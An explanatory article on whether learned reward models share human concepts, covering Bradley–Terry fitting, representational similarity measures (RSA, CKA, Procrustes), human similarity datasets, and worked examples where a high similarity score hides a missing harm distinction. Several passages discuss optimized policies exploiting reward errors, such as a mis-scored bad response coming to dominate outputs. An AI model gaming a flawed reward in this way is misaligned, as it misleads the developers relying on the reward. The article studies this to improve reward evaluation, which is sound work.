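# Measuring agreement between human concepts and the representations behind learned rewards

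## What would it mean for a learned reward to share human concepts?

A reward model is a learned function that gives an outcome, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's movement, a score meant to represent human preference. Developers use one when they cannot write a formula for what they want. They collect human judgments, fit the reward model to them, and train a second system, the policy, to produce outcomes that score highly. The score is the policy's only source of information about what the developers want.

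The reward model computes the score from internal features, which are long lists of numbers learned in training. A person judging the same outcomes uses concepts, such as whether the answer is honest, whether it is padded, or whether the coffee will spill. The two can rank thousands of training examples the same way on quite different grounds and then disagree on the next one, so researchers want to check the grounds as well as the rankings. Much of the method comes from research on representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same items with the same structure. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study it.

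### From comparisons to a reward direction

Most preference data consists of comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item i has a hidden positive strength, which one can write as e^r(i), and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength. This simplifies to

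P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) small on average. This penalty is close to zero when the chosen response leads by a wide margin and large when the rejected response leads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also warns that the comparisons do not settle what the reward should be outside the coverage of the data.

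The usual reward model for text is a language model with its output layer replaced. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns the prompt and response into a vector of features φ, normally read off at the last token. The reward head, a single linear layer with weights w, turns that vector into one number, r = w·φ. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted preference depends only on w·(φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)), so a preference amounts to a direction in feature space. That space has 2,048 dimensions for the small language model Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. A change in the features affects the reward only if it has a component along the reward direction w. A reward can therefore go wrong because the encoder lacks a distinction that people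 care about, or because the head gives that distinction the wrong weight.

### Correct feedback, wrong reward

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) states the problem formally for robotics. A person and a robot observe the same situation, the person with eyes and ears and the robot with cameras and joint sensors. Each reduces its observations to a representation of what matters for the task, with features φ_H for the person and φ_R for the robot. The person's reward is a function of φ_H, and the robot's learned reward is a function of φ_R. The person's feedback depends on φ_H, but the learning algorithm treats it as evidence about a function of φ_R. If the features do not match, the algorithm may recover the wrong reward even though the person made no mistake.

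Their example is a robot carrying a mug of coffee. It should move efficiently, hold the mug properly and keep away from the user's possessions. Suppose its features cover only the length of the path and the tilt of the mug. The person compares two movements that both keep the mug upright. One is 1.0 metre long and passes over an open laptop, and the other is 1.4 metres long and goes round it. The person correctly picks the detour. But in the robot's features the movements differ only by 0.4 metres of length, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model to this choice can only push the weight on length upward. The robot learns a reward for long paths and will take detours even across an empty table. More comparisons of the same kind reinforce the error.

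An extra feature can do as much harm as a missing one. If the robot also has a feature for the mug's position on the table, and the laptop is on the right in every training scene, then a reward for keeping the mug on the left explains all of the person's choices. The mug's position is a spurious correlate, a feature that tracks the intended reward in the training data but not in general, and a reward based on it fails when someone moves the laptop.

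Bobu and colleagues want a representation that captures everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, that people can teach with little effort, and that they can interpret. They fold these wishes into one measure of alignment:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

The sum is over situations. F is the matrix that best translates the robot's features into the person's, and λ is the penalty for each extra dimension in the robot's representation. The translation has to be linear because a more flexible one would need too many human labels to fit reliably.

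If the translation F is perfect and the person's reward is a weighted sum v·φ_H, then v·φ_H = (Fv)·φ_R, so a linear reward head with weights Fv reproduces that reward exactly. Training could then learn the right reward, but nothing guarantees that it will, since with the laptop always on the right a "keep left" head fits the data equally well. Nobody can observe φ_H directly, so experimenters infer it from labels or similarity judgments, or work in a simulation where they have fixed the person's features themselves. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve the optimization.

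### When the person overlooks something

In the coffee mug example, the robot lacks a feature that the person has. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) study the reverse mismatch in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Someone standing in a bike lane may not have noticed it, and an observer who assumes they have might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

Rane and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour instead of from comparisons. The standard method assumes that the person plans nearly optimally in the actual world, but people often plan in a simplified version of it, which they call a construal. In one example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers the bakery to the fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through a building that happens to be unlocked. Alice does not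 know this, so she walks to the fast-food place, and the standard method infers that she likes it better. The remedy is to infer the reward and her construal jointly from her path.

Rane and colleagues adapt a known bound on how much true-task performance can differ between a policy learned with the construal and one learned without it. The bound equals γ·R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest mismatch between the real and the construed dynamics, where R_max is the largest reward and γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. With R_max at 1, the multiplier is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99. Because these are only upper limits, they used a simulation to show that ignoring the construal can cause errors. In its grid mazes, blocks represented buildings and pale notches in them represented unlocked doors. A simulated walker who ignored the notches could reach the preferred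 goal in only one of three mazes. The reward-only method confidently inferred that the walker preferred the other goal, while the joint method inferred the correct preference.

A hundred people judged the same paths. In this hard case, 70% of them identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the reward-only method, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

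These results don't support a word as strong as "prerequisite." Both methods did equally well when the walker knew about the notches, and the researchers specified in advance, for the joint method, which feature a person might overlook. They acknowledge that real settings have countless such candidates. The study does show that ignoring a construal can reverse an inferred preference. *Concept Alignment*, a companion piece by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), argues the general thesis that people and machines must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align values, drawing on philosophy, cognitive science and deep learning.

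The observer needs both its own richer map and a model of Alice's, because removing the unlocked doors from its own map would not help her. So sharing human concepts can mean having features for what people care about, and also representing how a person saw the situation when giving feedback. Researchers' measurements of reward models deal almost entirely with the first.

### Three senses of agreement

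Even within that narrower question, "the model has the concept" could mean any of three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

One meaning is that the model represents the same pairs of items as similar, and the same pairs as different, as people do. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, trace this approach to psychologists who worked from people's similarity judgments. Its best-known modern form is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two systems' tables of pairwise differences. The comparison doesn't require naming the features either system uses, so it can be used on human minds. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that higher representational alignment does not always bring better performance or more aligned behaviour.

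Another claim is that a human-named attribute, such as honesty or distance from a laptop, is decodable, meaning that a linear probe (a linear model trained for the purpose) can predict it from the features. The translation term in Bobu and colleagues' formula imposes this kind of requirement on all of the person's features at once.

The strongest claim is that the reward model causally uses the attribute, meaning that changing only the attribute's representation changes the reward. Only an intervention can establish this directly, because probing the features doesn't test how they affect the reward.

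The coffee robot shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose it has exactly the person's features (path length, tilt and distance from the laptop) on the person's own scale. Its similarity structure is then perfect and every attribute is decodable. Both remain true if the reward head gives distance zero weight, but the robot then carries coffee over the keyboard. Now suppose the reward head gives distance a sound weight, but the distance feature is shrunk to a hundredth of its size and its weight is multiplied by a hundred. All rewards stay the same and a probe can still read the distance, but the similarity structure changes because two movements that differ only in their distance from the laptop now have almost identical representations. A bad reward can therefore get a higher similarity score than a good one.

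Something close to the zero-weight case occurs in real reward models. Luo and colleagues froze the encoder of a reward model built on Gemma-2B and trained a single reward head on it. For comparison, they took 100 other directions from a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the differences between chosen and rejected responses vary most. On a test of preferences about humour and entertainment, the trained head picked the right response 69% of the time, and the best of the other directions did so 96% of the time. Choosing the best of 100 after the fact inflates the result, and the test had only somewhat more than 80 examples, but the best of 100 random guessers would score only roughly 65%. The encoder evidently held information about humour that the trained head used poorly.

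### What counts as generalizing as intended

Whether a learned reward shares human concepts matters little to a designer unless it affects behaviour. A reward generalizes as intended if it ranks new outcomes as its designers would, including outcomes that a policy produces after training against it. Researchers can test this in two ways, and a reward may pass only one of the tests.

The easier test is ranking accuracy on shifted data. The experimenter gathers comparisons that differ from the training data in some known respect, for example with the laptop on the left, and counts how often the reward model picks the response that the designers prefer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model needs only to put responses in the same order as the true reward does, which is a reason to score its rankings and ignore the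 numbers behind them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a large public test in this style, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In most domains the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the older RewardBench, which suggests that accuracy on familiar material had overstated how good they were.

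The more demanding test measures the true value of the optimized policy by training a policy against the learned reward, then judging its outputs by the standard the designers really hold. The two tests can give different results because optimization changes which outcomes occur. A common training method keeps the policy near a reference policy while raising its reward. Its ideal result weights the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward and the temperature β sets how strongly the reward changes the policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) shows that this exponential magnifies errors wherever the learned reward is high, so a small average error on reference data does not ensure a good policy.

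Suppose a reward model orders ordinary responses correctly, all within a narrow band of scores, but one response in a thousand is bad and gets ten points too many. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one bad response, so ranking accuracy is at least 99.8%. Yet at β = 1, optimization multiplies the weight of bad responses by e^10, about 22,000, and they make up about 96% of what the optimized policy produces. For this reason, Higuchi and colleagues judge a learned reward by the gap in true reward between the policy it induces and a target policy. Stretching the top of the reward scale also changes the policy, even though it leaves every ranking intact.

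Experiments support this worry. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after policy training. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where a system draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The scores were less useful for predicting the results of full policy training. Those results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the top-ranked reward model was not reliably the best choice. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as a distribution shift, since the reward model learns from one policy's outputs and then scores another's. Periodically retraining the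 reward model on reweighted data, to keep up with the changing policy, significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks.

The policy test requires a source of truth independent of the reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to check all 25,600 responses that a small language model produced in each training run. Under the proposed reward, the average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward. Honesty and tact have no answer key, so an experimenter studying them must pay people for new judgments of the policy's outputs or fall back on a simulated task in which the true reward is a known formula.

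## How is a model's similarity structure compared with human judgments?

Comparing a model's similarity structure with human judgments requires two tables of pairwise differences, one for the model and one for people. Experimenters can compute the model's table directly from its features, but they have to build the human table from what people say or choose.

### Collecting the human judgments

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how similar pairs of items are. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, show a seven-step scale for pairs of colours, running from "completely dissimilar" to "completely similar." This works for a few dozen items, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 100 items make 4,950 pairs and 1,854 items make about 1.7 million. People also use such scales differently, so one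 person's "somewhat similar" may be another's "very similar."

Spatial arrangement collects similarity judgments for many pairs at once. A participant places images on a screen so that similar ones lie close together, and the experimenter measures the distances between them. In *MM-MDS*, Hout, Goldinger and Brady (2014) used this method for 240 categories of everyday objects, with 16 or 17 photographs each. One arrangement of 16 photographs yields 120 distances. However, a flat screen cannot show every similarity structure, since participants cannot, for example, place four objects so that all are equally far apart. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants repeated the task with different numbers of objects until their arrangements reached a preset level of consistency.

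The largest datasets use odd-one-out triplets, in which a participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Participants don't need a rating scale, and the third image provides context. A cat and a dog go together when the third image is a sofa, but if it is a wolf, the dog may go with the wolf instead. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, collected 4.70 million such judgments from 12,340 people. The photographs came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 nameable objects. These objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the judgments covered less than half a percent of them.

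### From choices to an embedding

A statistical model fills in the rest. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced the usual one, called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding). It gives each object a list of numbers, one per dimension, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. Each number represents how much of some property the object has. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, and the chance that a participant keeps a pair together is proportional to e^s. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) gives the formula in full:

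P(i and j kept together) = e^s_ij / (e^s_ij + e^s_ik + e^s_jk)

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "found indoors," and a cat has the values (1, 1), a dog (2, 0) and a sofa (0, 1). The similarity is 2 for the cat and dog, 1 for the cat and sofa, and 0 for the dog and sofa. The probability that the cat and dog are paired, leaving the sofa as the odd one out, is e²/(e² + e + 1), or about 0.67. The probability is 0.24 that the dog is the odd one out and 0.09 that the cat is. This is the Bradley–Terry idea with three options instead of two.

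Fitting the model means adjusting the objects' numbers to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes unneeded numbers to zero. Hebart and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions, most of which people can easily name, such as "colourful" or "animal-related." The fitted model gives a similarity for every pair of objects, including pairs no participant saw together.

The figure of 66 dimensions depends partly on the fitting method. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) used a different method on the same judgments and needed only 35 dimensions. Its embedding predicted 63.97% of held-out choices, compared with 64.12% for the 66-dimensional one.

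The number of judgments needed depends on how fine the distinctions are. Hebart and colleagues found that overall prediction had already levelled off at 1.46 million judgments, which gave 49 dimensions. Roughly tripling the data did not improve overall prediction, but it did improve estimates of similarity within categories, such as between two animals, on seven of eight separate sets of ratings. A narrower domain does not necessarily need fewer judgments. For 600 photographs of materials, *Core dimensions of human material perception* used more than 1.8 million triplets to find 36 dimensions. Similarity within categories matters for reward models because they mostly compare two answers to the same prompt, which are more like two animals than an animal and a sofa.

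### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA to neuroscience in 2008, as a way to compare brain recordings with computational models. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, follow a standard version:

1. Show the model N items and record its feature vector for each.
2. For every pair of items, compute one minus the Pearson correlation between their two vectors. The results fill an N-by-N dissimilarity matrix.
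3. Build the same kind of matrix from the human embedding.
4. Take the entries above the diagonal of each matrix. The diagonal holds only zeros, and the lower half repeats the upper half.
5. Rank the entries in each list and correlate the ranks (Spearman's correlation).

A cat, a dog, a sofa and a chair form six pairs. Suppose people order them, from most to least alike, as cat–dog, sofa–chair, cat–sofa, cat–chair, dog–sofa and dog–chair, and the model's order swaps the first two pairs and the last two. Four pairs are then off by one rank each, and the rank correlation is 1 − 6·4/(6·35), or about 0.89. Because only ranks are compared, the model has to order the pairs as people do but doesn't have to reproduce the size of the differences.

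If an experimenter picks the model layer that agrees best with people and scores it on the same items, the score will be slightly too high. Mehta and Bonner therefore chose the layer using 370 objects and reported its score on the other 1,484, which form about 1.1 million pairs.

### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019 for comparing neural networks with one another. It starts from similarities instead of differences. First subtract from each feature its average over all items. Then let K_ij be the dot product of items i and j in one system, and L_ij the same for the other system. The linear version of CKA is

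CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all i and j. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have no overlap. Because the formula multiplies raw values, pairs with large entries count for more, whereas RSA with ranks gives every pair the same say.

RSA and CKA ignore different changes to the features, and neither set matches the changes that a reward head can absorb:

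| Change to the model's features | RSA score (as above) | Linear CKA score | Can a refitted linear reward head undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the features | Same | Same | Yes |
| Multiply everything by 10 | Same | Same | Yes |
| Rotate the whole feature space | Usually changes | Same | Yes |
| Add one fixed vector to every item | Usually changes | Same | Yes, since only reward differences matter |
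| Stretch a single feature tenfold | Usually changes | Usually changes | Yes |
| Triple the whole vector of one item | Same | Usually changes | Not in general |

In the cat, dog and sofa example, multiplying "found indoors" by ten lowers the CKA between the old and new features from 1 to 0.86. A refitted head can still keep every reward the same, as with the coffee robot's shrunken distance feature. The last row shows the opposite problem. Multiplying a response's feature vector by three triples its reward under a fixed head but leaves RSA with correlation distance unchanged.

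The RSA rows also depend on the choice of distance. Cosine distance doesn't subtract each vector's own average, so a rotation no longer affects the score. A study that reports an RSA score without naming the distance therefore leaves out part of the result.

### Noise ceilings

People disagree about which object is the odd one out, so no model can predict every choice. If 68 out of 100 people pick the sofa, a model that gives a single answer can match at most 68 of them. A noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variation. Hebart and colleagues estimated it at about 68% for choices by different people in THINGS, so their embedding's score of 64% is close to the limit.

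Hebart and colleagues also showed some participants the same triplet again after 16 to 20 others, and these participants repeated their choice 86% of the time. Some may have remembered their answer, so the researchers treat 86% as an upper bound on consistency. Even so, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the disagreement comes from people holding stable but different views rather than from careless clicking.

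Guessing would pick the human odd one out in about 33% of triplets in this task. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the language model Llama 3 70B a description of each THINGS object and took the features from which it predicts the object's name. Similarities between these features predicted the human choice in 52.4% of triplets, against a ceiling of 67.7%. This is 77% of the ceiling, but only 56% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

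The same model looks better on SimLex-999, a standard test of word similarity, where its similarities had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs. Xu and colleagues found that it did worst on triplets where people relied on colour or texture. The participants had seen photographs and the model had only read text, so part of the shortfall may come from missing information about the objects rather than a different way of organizing them.

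### Whose judgments?

In THINGS, "human similarity" means the pooled choices of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports a mean age of about 37, but more than 5,000 of the 12,340 workers gave no age. The database's creators chose its objects to represent American English. Because individuals differ consistently, the pooled embedding may fit no single person well, and Hebart and colleagues suggest building models of individual participants.

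For a reward designer, the instructions matter as much as the sample. The workers judged which object was the most different, without any purpose in mind. A person choosing a mug for a robot to carry would group objects by whether they spill, and the general similarity data don't show how much weight to give that property.

### Language models and the meaning of words

Three recent studies compare current models with people on words and images, though none involves a learned reward. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 openly available language models with 270 million to 9 billion parameters. The human data come from a task in which people choose which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The study used 2,539 word triplets, each with at least 17 judgments, and took the majority's choice as the human answer. The average person agreed with the majority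 82% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Linhardt and colleagues measured each model in two ways. For representational agreement, they compared the words' feature vectors and counted how often the word closer to the third was the majority's choice. For behavioural agreement, they asked the model the question in a prompt and read its answer. The two measures diverge sharply in small models. The table gives the share of matches for two families of models that developers had further trained to follow instructions, a step called instruction tuning:

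| Model | Parameters (billions) | Features, best layer | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Model size barely affects the features, but it determines whether the answers reflect them. Formatting errors explain little of the gap, since only 4% of the smallest Qwen model's answers were invalid. The small models apparently represent distinctions that don't show up in their answers, much as Luo and colleagues' reward model did with humour. Because such a model's features match human judgments better than its answers do, an experimenter who measured only one would misjudge the other.

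Instruction tuning made a larger difference than model size. It raised the Qwen models' feature scores from about 0.66 to about 0.79 but barely changed the scores of some other model families. Feature scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer of each model scored best on the full set of triplets.

Agreement with the majority also doesn't show how divided people were. Linhardt and colleagues tested whether a model's features separate the two options more clearly when people agree more, and found a correlation below 0.4 for every model. This would be a weakness in a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry formula is supposed to return 55% for a close choice and 95% for an obvious one.

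The language models scored high, but in 2023 Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found only limited agreement between image models and human similarity judgments. Other researchers have since used such judgments to retrain image encoders, while Mehta and Bonner changed the training task.

### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Image encoders commonly learn by sorting photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, many as narrow as a breed of dog. Mehta and Bonner tested how coarse the categories can be. They took the features of 1.26 million photographs from an existing encoder, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They found the direction along which the features vary most and split the photographs at the median. Splitting again along the second and third directions gave four classes and then eight. They then trained networks from scratch to predict only these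 labels.

A network trained on eight classes agreed with people more closely than the same network trained on all 1,000, as measured by RSA with the THINGS embedding. The eight-class network also scored higher than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. Its similarities were closer to the human ones for 82% of the objects. Networks trained on coarse labels for 10,000 photographs beat the 1,000-class network trained on about a million. Three more modern architectures showed the same advantage for coarse labels, with one trained network per condition.

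CLIP's labels might have carried over its knowledge of human captions, so Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors. These labels still contained some human knowledge, but only three yes-or-no answers per photograph. The network trained on them also matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network did, though slightly less well than the one trained on CLIP's labels.

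Mehta and Bonner's claim to have beaten all the pretrained models is less well supported than the comparison with 1,000 classes, because they did not statistically test the differences from the pretrained models. Their error bars also leave out disagreement among people, because the human embedding is held fixed.

The result reflects the measure as well as the networks. The human embedding separates animals, food and vehicles sharply, and so do the coarsely trained networks. Most of the roughly one million pairs combine objects from different categories, so a network can score well on them while distinguishing poorly between similar objects. Mehta and Bonner report an advantage in all ten broad categories they examined, but they computed it by comparing each object with all the others, not only those in its category. They acknowledge that fine-grained recognition requires further learning.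 A network with a high overall score may therefore miss distinctions that a reward depends on.

### Accuracy and human-like errors

Better performance on a task doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people either. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 vision models four tests of how they group visual input. The models ranged from small image encoders to commercial systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, the models identified objects from 80 black silhouettes, a task ten people had also done.

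This test measures whether a model fails on the same images as people, not whether its features have the same similarity structure. Two observers who are each right 72% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on about 60% of images by luck alone. The study therefore uses a corrected score:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 80% of the images, κ is 0.5. Pairs of people averaged 0.49, which served as the ceiling.

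Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these reached the human ceiling for κ. SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, got 84% right with a κ of 0.37, while CLIP got 75% right with a κ of 0.45. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, 0.59, and got 78% right. Each score is very uncertain because there were only 80 images.

The paper's title overstates its findings. Across all 45 models, accuracy and κ had a positive rank correlation of 0.38, so the more accurate models tended to be somewhat more human-like in their errors. The data do support the weaker claim that accuracy is a poor guide to human-likeness. Success on another grouping test is also a poor guide, since the rank correlations between tests ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

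Another test used 500 THINGS triplets. GPT-5.5 did best, matching the human choice in 56% of triplets, and CLIP was the best encoder at 50%. None of the seven open models that give text answers to questions about images scored above 39%, the score for always naming the same position. Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of the structure in these models' image encoders reaches their answers, a gap like the one in small language models. The comparison between the encoders and the other models isn't exact, because the encoders received three separate images and the other models received one numbered picture.

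Athreya and Malladi set the ceiling for this test at 86.3%, which matches how often people in Hebart and colleagues' study made the same choice when they saw a triplet twice. Different people agree only about 68% of the time. GPT-5.5's score is 65% of the 86.3% ceiling and 83% of the 68% one. The 68% ceiling is the right one for predicting the choice of a single, unknown person. A model predicting the majority choice of a large group could in principle be right every time, so neither ceiling applies.

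## Can a high overall similarity score hide a missing reward-relevant distinction?

A high overall similarity score can hide a missing reward-relevant distinction, meaning a difference between items that changes the reward the designers intended. The score pools all the differences that people notice, so a model can score almost perfectly while lacking the only distinction the reward depends on.

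### Four actions

Suppose a chatbot can give four answers. A is harmless and about cooking, B is harmful and about cooking, C is harmless and about car repair, and D is harmful and about car repair. Topic is 0 for cooking and 1 for car repair, and harm is 0 for harmless answers and 1 for harmful ones. When people judge how similar the answers are, they pay much more attention to topic than to harm, so we can represent their judgments by placing each answer at the point (3 × topic, harm). The intended reward is minus harm.

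Now take two models. One drops harm and places each answer at 3 × topic. The other keeps only harm. These are the squared distances for the six pairs:

| Pair | Differs in | People | Model that drops harm | Model that keeps only harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | harm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A–C | topic | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A–D | both | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B–C | both | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B–D | topic | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C–D | harm | 1 | 0 | 1 |

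The first two columns of distances average 6.67 for people and 6 for the model. Multiplying each pair's deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 102. The squared deviations sum to 97.3 for people and 108 for the model, so the correlation is 102/√(97.3 × 108), or about 0.995. The same calculation for the model that keeps only harm gives −4.67/√(97.3 × 1.33), or about −0.41.

The model with the nearly perfect score can't express the intended reward because it places A and B at the same point. Every reward head therefore gives them the same reward, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 50% chance that A is preferred, no matter how many people prefer it. More comparisons won't help and can even make the learned reward worse. If the training data compared only A with D, the reward head would learn to penalize car repair.

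Two labels are enough to learn the correct reward from the model with the negative score. If A is worth 0 and B is worth −1, the linear reward that fits both labels is the negative of the model's single feature. This reward is also correct for C and D, although neither label concerned car repair.

Different measures give different scores but the same order. The table below includes orthogonal Procrustes, an older method that rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and scores the remaining mismatch.

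| Measure | Model that drops harm | Model that keeps only harm |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, squared distances, ordinary correlation | 0.995 | −0.41 |
| RSA, squared distances, rank correlation | 0.87 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.994 | 0.11 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes, as an angle rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

### The fourth power

A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and stretching a dimension by a factor c multiplies its term by c². Correlation and CKA then multiply these entries together, so the dimension's weight in the score grows by a factor of c⁴. Here the scale of topic is three times that of harm, so topic gets 81 times the weight.

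If dimensions are uncorrelated, the linear CKA score after deleting some of them is the square root of the share of weight that remains. Deleting harm leaves a score of √(81/82), or 0.994. If topic had ten times the scale of harm instead of three, the score would be 0.99995. With many dimensions, the score can stay high even if their scales are equal. Hebart and colleagues found 66 dimensions in the THINGS judgments. Deleting one of 66 equally strong, uncorrelated dimensions would leave a CKA of 0.992.

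Cloos, Li and colleagues derived a closely related result in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) and checked it on recordings from monkeys' brains. They replaced one principal component of the recordings with noise of equal variance and compared the altered data with the original. CKA fell in proportion to the square of the component's variance, which is again the fourth power of its scale. A measure related to the Procrustes measure fell in proportion to the variance itself, so it is more sensitive to small components.

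They also tested whether a high score guarantees that task information is present. Starting from random numbers, they adjusted an artificial dataset until its similarity to the recordings was close to the maximum, and checked along the way what a decoder could read from it. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. CKA came close to 1 while a decoder could still tell less from the artificial data than from the recordings about which one the monkey was attending to. The Procrustes score at which the task information appeared was about 0.5 for one dataset and above 0.8 for another, so there was no usable threshold for a "good" score.

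Similarity scores can miss the loss of useful information in a trained language model, as well as in an artificial dataset built to maximize a score. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took features from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted their principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes detected the change after about 85% of the components were gone, when accuracy was 70%.

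A more sensitive measure can instead overstate differences. A variant of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any linear stretching of the features, detected the deletions once about 55% of the components had been removed. But it also rated the seventh layer of one BERT copy as more different from the seventh layer of another copy than from any other layer in its own network. Ding and colleagues therefore favour Procrustes as a compromise, though in the four-action example it also rates the wrong model as a much better match.

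### Small features can matter

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether a trained network devotes more of its representation to the features that matter. They trained small networks to report two properties of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one position, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other positions was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and both mattered equally to the output.

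The features nevertheless varied mostly with the easy property. In a plot of the two largest principal components, the inputs formed two clusters according to the easy property, and the hard one had almost no visible effect. The gap narrowed but did not close when the networks were trained on the hard property first. A property present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less of the variation than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for both. Serious harm is presumably rare in ordinary chatbot answers and harder to recognize than topic, so it would probably account for little of the variation even in an encoder that represents it well.

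The hard property accounted for only a small share of the variation in the features, but it still had a substantial role in the computation. By shifting the features along the direction for that property, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer about it without changing the answer about the easy property. This took a smaller shift than flipping the answer about the easy property did.

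Under RSA, some pairs of these networks that computed the same hard properties were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy ones. So a low score can also be misleading, because the two networks may still share a computation.

Their last experiment comes closest to training a reward head. They trained new classifiers on the finished features to predict a label that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well, then tested them on examples where the two disagreed. When both properties were strongly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A reward head trained on features like these might learn topic instead of harm if the two are correlated in the training data, even though the encoder represents both.

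The bias towards easy properties isn't universal. One family of image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and some combinations of training settings reversed the bias in the small networks. A reward model's encoder also learns from far richer data than strings of zeros and ones. The experiments show that a property's share of the variance may not match its importance, but they don't show how large the mismatch is in any particular reward model.

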